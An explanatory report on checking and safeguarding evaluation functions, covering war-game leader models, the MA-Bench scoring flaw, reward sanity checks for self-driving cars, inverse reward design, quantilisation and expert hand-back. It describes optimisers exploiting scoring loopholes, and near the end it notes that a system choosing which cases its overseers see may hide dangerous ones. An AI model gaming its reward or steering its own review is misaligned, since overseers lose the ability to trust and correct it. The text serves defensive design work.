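In the 1980s RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, developed programs that stood in for Soviet and American leaders in simulated wars. The programs were meant to encode judgements that nobody had been able to test. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), who describe the programs in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, acknowledged that the subject had no real experts, because there had been few superpower crises and no superpower wars.

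An analyst began by writing a short essay on a leader's outlook and temperament, then filled in a checklist of traits such as willingness to use nuclear weapons. After sketching the leader's likely decisions in a few key situations, the analyst wrote if-then rules. The program used these rules to assess its current situation, prospects and risks, and to rank war plans. It simulated the top-ranked plan and moved down the list if that plan failed.

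In one example, an imagined Soviet leader has invaded Iran and met American forces. He first considers a larger conventional attack. If the simulations predict that it will fail, he settles for partial gains instead of turning to nuclear weapons. Davis and colleagues preferred such rankings of options to a search for the best plan because vague and conflicting goals are hard to turn into exact rules.

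Davis and colleagues also wrote several versions of each modelled leader, which they called "Ivans" and "Sams", instead of averaging analysts' opinions into one. This let users see how much a result depended on assumptions about the opponent. But the main evidence that the models were realistic was that they covered the issues people raised in war games, a conclusion Davis and colleagues called subjective. They listed many improvements, including testing plans against worst-case assumptions. By April 1986 they had not used the models in an applied study.

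### Severity and vetoes in MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether language models can do the first step of military planning, in which staff work out what the problem is. Planning experts wrote its ten fictional crises and the 1,257 criteria for judging a model's analysis. In one crisis, for example, a good analysis should keep an operation to protect civilians separate from plans for regime change.

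The experts gave each criterion a severity. A requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, and an error costs 5 or, if it is critical, 9. The score is:

score = (points for requirements met − points for errors made) / total points for requirements

The formula for this score contains no veto, although the paper calls the score "veto-carrying" and defines a critical error as one that partial credit must not offset. Suppose a rubric has requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one critical error. An analysis that meets every requirement but makes the error scores 7/16, or 0.44, the same as one that avoids the error but misses the 9-point requirement.

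In the actual rubrics, a critical error matters much less. The requirements for each crisis are worth about 720 points on average, so a critical error lowers the score by just over 0.01. The top model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574 while making 1.8 critical errors per analysis. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 1.4 per analysis, but came fifth. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report the number of critical errors separately, so a commander could veto any analysis that contains one. This would rule out most of the models' analyses, since they averaged about two critical errors each.

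Replacing the experts' severity weights with equal weights barely changed the ranking of the 20 models. The models' main weakness was inference. They met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a single document, but only 33% of those they had to infer.

A language model graded the analyses, and four trained planners checked a sample of its grades. The model matched the planners' majority verdict 78% of the time, about as often as could be expected given how often the planners disagreed with one another. It did worse on critical errors. In 22 verdicts on such errors, the planners judged that the analysis had avoided the error 91% of the time, and the model only 55%. The planners' notes suggested confusion over whether a "pass" meant making the error or avoiding it, and the researchers corrected 13 criteria before the main test. If some of the confusion remains, the published counts of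 critical errors may be too high.

MA-Bench includes no analyses written by people, so its scores can't show how a model compares with a planning staff. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also have yet to show that a higher score means a better analysis. That would require experts to read whole analyses alongside the original documents and judge which they would rather plan from.

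## Checking the function and limiting the harm of its errors

Reviewers can find many faults in an evaluation function by reading it before any system acts on it. Other faults appear only when an optimiser searches for high scores, and some only after months of use. Builders therefore need several kinds of check, and ways to limit the damage from errors that the checks miss.

### Eight checks on paper

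*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight "sanity checks" for reward functions, most of which need only the formula and some arithmetic. The checks also work for other evaluation functions.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for how the system behaves instead of for results | Results that are themselves poor proxies |
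| Preference order | A bad outcome that scores higher than a clearly better one | Pairs that nobody thinks to compare |
| Indifference points | Willingness to take too much or too little risk | Any risk the reviewer didn't test |
| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns points | Loopholes that the optimiser hasn't found yet |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that don't affect the score | Outcomes that nobody has thought of |
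| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that count twice | Overlaps that appear only in unusual scenarios |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that suit only the system used to tune them | Weights that were wrong from the start |
| Incomplete description | Unstated settings, such as a time limit | Faults in a fully described function |

A function that fails any of the top four checks has a fault. Failing one of the others is a reason to look more closely.

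Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 gave points for behaviour such as staying in the centre of the lane or steering straight, which is usually good but is wrong when a driver has to swerve. All eight teams that explained their design process had adjusted the function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully described its function and settings.

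Almost anyone would rather a car stayed parked than drove halfway to its destination and crashed. Most alarmingly, in seven of the nine papers that gave enough detail to score both outcomes, the crash scored higher. Under one function, a car that drove 500 metres and then crashed scored 501 points, while a parked car scored 0.

### The crash rate a function accepts

The two functions that ranked these outcomes correctly still allowed far too many crashes. One of them, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, scores attempts to cross an intersection. It deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds, and the attempt ends after 20 seconds if the car doesn't move.

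| Outcome | Points for time | Points for result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |

If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, so the function scores driving above staying parked unless the car crashes in more than 16.5% of attempts, about one in six. Part of the problem is the one-point penalty for staying parked. Without it, the limit would be 7.3%, which is still far too high. To bring the limit down to one crash in 100,000 crossings, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

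A learner facing such a penalty might avoid it by never moving. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the driving improves.

None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, according to a rough estimate. One was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody, but the others were for simulations of ordinary driving.

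In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no other framework for validating reward functions in driving. They point out that driving is too complex for anyone to search for every loophole by hand, and suggest using programs to generate dangerous scenarios.

### Agreement with held-out labels

The next check, comparing the function's scores with held-out expert labels, can reveal wrong weights and missing features that looked harmless on paper.

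*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agreement figure helps people set weights. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how their function scored pairs of landings that an expert had compared. Six also saw a version of Kendall's tau that summarised how well their function agreed with the expert. Systems trained on these six people's functions touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few people its true size is very uncertain.

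Once people adjust the weights to raise the agreement rate, the labels used to measure it are no longer held out, so the final check needs fresh labels, and enough of them. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study using a racing game, found that the agreement rate predicted which functions would produce better driving, at a rate well above chance, only after about 100 expert preferences. Even with 100 labels, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

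Held-out labels can also miss any fault that the fitting labels missed, as they probably would have with Crafty's king-safety weights.

### Moving the weights

Experts are rarely sure of their weights, so the builder should ask them for a plausible range and check whether the decision changes within it. This is called sensitivity analysis.

The flood planners gave 100 points to moving people, 50 to clear roads and 30 to cost, and plan B won. Suppose they would also accept anything from 30 to 70 points for roads and from 15 to 45 for cost. Before dividing by the total number of points, B's lead over A is:

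lead = 0.25 × points for roads + 0.6 × points for cost − 20

| Points for roads | Points for cost | B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | +10.5 |
| 30 | 30 | +5.5 |
| 50 | 15 | +1.5 |
| 30 | 15 | −3.5 |

Lowering either weight alone leaves B ahead, but lowering both puts A ahead. A builder who varies one weight at a time would wrongly conclude that B stays ahead throughout both ranges. A wins in only about 3% of the combinations in those ranges, so if all combinations are equally likely, the planners could reasonably go with B. If A won in 40%, they should compare the two plans directly.

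Sensitivity analysis requires no new labels, but it tests only the features that are already in the function.

### Labelling what the system selects

Experts should also label the options that the optimiser selects, because errors are concentrated among them. Suppose a program scores 1,000 flood plans and the experts agree with 99% of its verdicts. The other ten are cheap plans that flood a hospital, and they get the ten highest scores, so the program will always choose a disastrous plan. Experts who label 100 plans at random have a 35% chance of missing all ten, but they would find the problem immediately by labelling the ten highest-scoring plans.

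The builder should run the optimiser at full strength for this test, since a weaker search may not reach the loopholes. Even if experts find no bad plans among 100 selected ones, the true rate of bad plans could still be about 3%. Labelling only selected plans misses good ones that the function scores too low, so some labels should come from a random sample.

A high average score on a driving benchmark can hide errors in the scoring function. A widely used score called EPDMS multiplies a car's marks for avoiding serious violations, such as collisions, by a weighted average of its marks for qualities such as progress and lane keeping. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, report that trained human drivers average 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1 on it. But the score penalises a driver who strays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, even to pass a stopped vehicle.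 In 663 pairs of paths that set lane keeping against progress, the paper's main author preferred the human driver's path 608 times.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, selected recordings in which human drivers scored badly and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable. A reasonable drive had a higher EPDMS than an unreasonable one 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Their own method, which uses a model to select the rules that apply to each scene, reached 79%. It was trained on labels from the same collection, so it may do less well elsewhere.

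A simpler repair is to excuse a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that EPDMS does this, and *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the software could penalise such violations. The filter avoids penalising sensible manoeuvres, but it also excuses human mistakes, and annotators judged 15.3% of the drives in Sun and colleagues' collection unreasonable. It also can't help in a new scenario that has no human drive for comparison.

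### PlanContext's audit

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that keeps a traffic scene the same and changes the navigation command, for example from "straight" to "left". Automatic rules determine whether a driving model should have followed the new command and whether it did so safely. The benchmark covers 23 models and 9,561 cases.

Changing one input revealed a weakness that the usual driving score didn't measure. Eight models scored above 85 out of 100 on an older version of EPDMS, but when a new route was immediately available, none of them took it successfully more than 1.8% of the time. The best model at this task succeeded 22.5% of the time and had a driving score of 81.

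Three reviewers with backgrounds in autonomous driving then audited the automatic verdicts. They independently inspected 500 random cases and all 23 models' responses to each, without seeing the verdicts. After discussing their judgements, they disagreed with about 0.7% of the 11,500 verdicts. They also found three cases in the wrong category and an ambiguity in the source data, where a "left" command could mean a turn, a lane change or a sharp bend.

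This is a good result, and few of the benchmarks described so far have been audited so thoroughly. But 0.7% is an average over six categories of very different sizes. Cases where the car should take a new route immediately make up 3.5% of the benchmark, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 17 of them, which together have about 400 verdicts. If all of the roughly 80 errors were in this category, a fifth of those verdicts would be wrong.

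Rare successes cause a similar problem. When the command called for a lane change, the models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, so a rule that marked every attempt as a failure would have appeared more than 99% accurate. Auditing similar numbers of passes and failures from each category would be more informative.

Li and colleagues also tested how the weights in their main score affect the ranking of models. The score combines success at taking new routes with success at ignoring commands the car shouldn't follow yet, or at all. When they varied the weight on new routes from 30% to 70%, the top model stayed first, but others moved by up to five places.

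### Treating the function as evidence

No set of checks will find every error, so it helps if the system doesn't take its function too literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written function as evidence of what its designers want, interpreted in light of the scenarios they had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her function on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the function doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

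Inverse reward design assumes that authors tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the scenarios they test:

P(written function | true preferences) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in those scenarios)

A higher β means more trust in the authors' skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true preferences. Alice's maps had no lava, so a penalty for lava, a bonus for it or neither would have led to the same behaviour there. Her function therefore provides no evidence about which of the three she wants.

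Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. The robot plans using three possible values for a step on lava.

| Value of a step on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | +4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −5 | −16 | −10 |

The direct route has the better average, −6 against −10, so a robot that averaged over the possibilities would still go into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

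In simulations on small grid maps, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the function literally. This held even when the designer had built no feature for lava and the robot had only raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the familiar types, because inferring the possible preferences from classified terrain is harder than inferring them from raw readings.

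The method makes a robot too cautious, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. It also requires a lot of computation, and it can fail if none of the candidate preferences is close to the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving the problem.

### Choosing the next scenario to show the expert

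A program can also help designers find gaps before the system is used. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate function for each environment, and the method combines them as evidence about one set of preferences. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the program chooses the next environment, picking the one where the designer's revised function should most reduce the program's uncertainty about the true weights.

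He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote functions for a simulated car merging into another lane. The experts revised their functions over four rounds, using environments chosen by the program, at random, or by how crowded the road was. The researchers then counted violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, in environments the experts hadn't seen. The functions written with the program's help led to the fewest violations.

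Crowded roads were less useful because earlier revisions had probably already dealt with them. The program found subtler cases, including a car crash on an almost empty road and some near misses. A search for rule violations would have overlooked the near misses because they broke none of the researchers' rules.

The study used a simplified driving task and a small group of experts, so its results are encouraging but not strong evidence for real cars. The method also needs a simulator that covers what the system will encounter in use, since it can't show the expert lava, for example, if the simulator contains none.

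### Limiting the search

A builder can also reduce the harm from errors by optimising less. Suppose one option in 1,000 exploits a loophole that gives it a huge score. A system that searches 1,000 options and takes the best has a 63% chance of choosing such an option. If it stops after ten, the chance is about 1%. But when there is no loophole, stopping after ten leads to a worse choice, worth 1.1 on average instead of 2.3 in the earlier calculation.

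In training, stopping early means keeping a version of the model from before the quality of its answers began to fall, though stopping too soon gives up real improvement. The training score can't be used to tell when the decline began, but experts can label a sample of answers from several versions. Checking 50 answers from each of ten versions takes 500 labels. The measure that Mahmoud and colleagues computed from the trained model alone could narrow down which versions to check.

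Another approach is to choose at random from the options with good scores, which researchers call quantilisation. If the system picks from the top ten of 1,000 options (1%), on average at most one of the ten exploits the loophole, so the chance of a bad choice is about 10% instead of 63%. With normally distributed errors and no loophole, the chosen option is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the top one.

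This gives up less value than stopping after ten options, but it is riskier. The risk also accumulates, so 100 decisions, each with a 10% chance of a bad choice, would lead to about ten bad choices. The method works only if bad options are rare to begin with, so choosing at random won't help if another optimiser has already filled the list with loopholes.

### Handing scenarios back to experts

The system can pass a scenario to an expert when the function's score for it is unreliable. Builders can write simple rules that do this when a feature lies outside the range in the labelled scenarios, when several plausible sets of weights favour different actions, or when an option scores far higher than any the experts have labelled.

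Suppose a system handles 10,000 scenarios a day and hands 2% of them back to experts. At two minutes each, these take nearly seven hours a day, which is full-time work for one person. At 10%, the work would take about five people. A rule that hands back fewer scenarios saves the experts' time but lets more bad decisions through.

Delay can also cause harm. A hospital may be able to wait an hour for a second opinion, but a car approaching an obstacle can't, so it needs a safe default such as slowing down. The rules can also miss an unfamiliar scenario. If the sensors classify lava as grass, every feature looks normal and the robot won't ask for help.

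### When to ask for new labels

Builders should decide in advance what will make them ask experts for new labels once a system is in use. Some events should trigger a request automatically, such as a new optimiser, a new model judge, a change in professional guidelines or a new kind of option. Monitoring can reveal other reasons to ask. Scores may rise while results stay the same, the mix of scenarios may shift, or staff may start overriding the system, as happened when hospitals received lungs outside the order the system set.

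Small regular samples can catch slower changes. Suppose experts label 100 selected scenarios each month and normally disagree with the function on five. If the builders investigate whenever there are 11 or more disagreements, they will have a false alarm about once every seven years. If the true disagreement rate doubles to 10%, they have about a 40% chance of noticing it in any one month. A larger sample would catch the change sooner but take more expert time.

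The people who check the system should not depend on it for their evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of AI systems that increasingly train and evaluate themselves, argues that human review can act as a veto only if it is independent of the model, its evaluator and the process that generates its training tasks. If the system chooses which cases the experts see, it may leave out rare but dangerous ones.

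New labels may lead the builders to change a weight or add a feature. The optimiser will then select different scenarios, and the experts need to label a sample of those before anyone relies on the new version.
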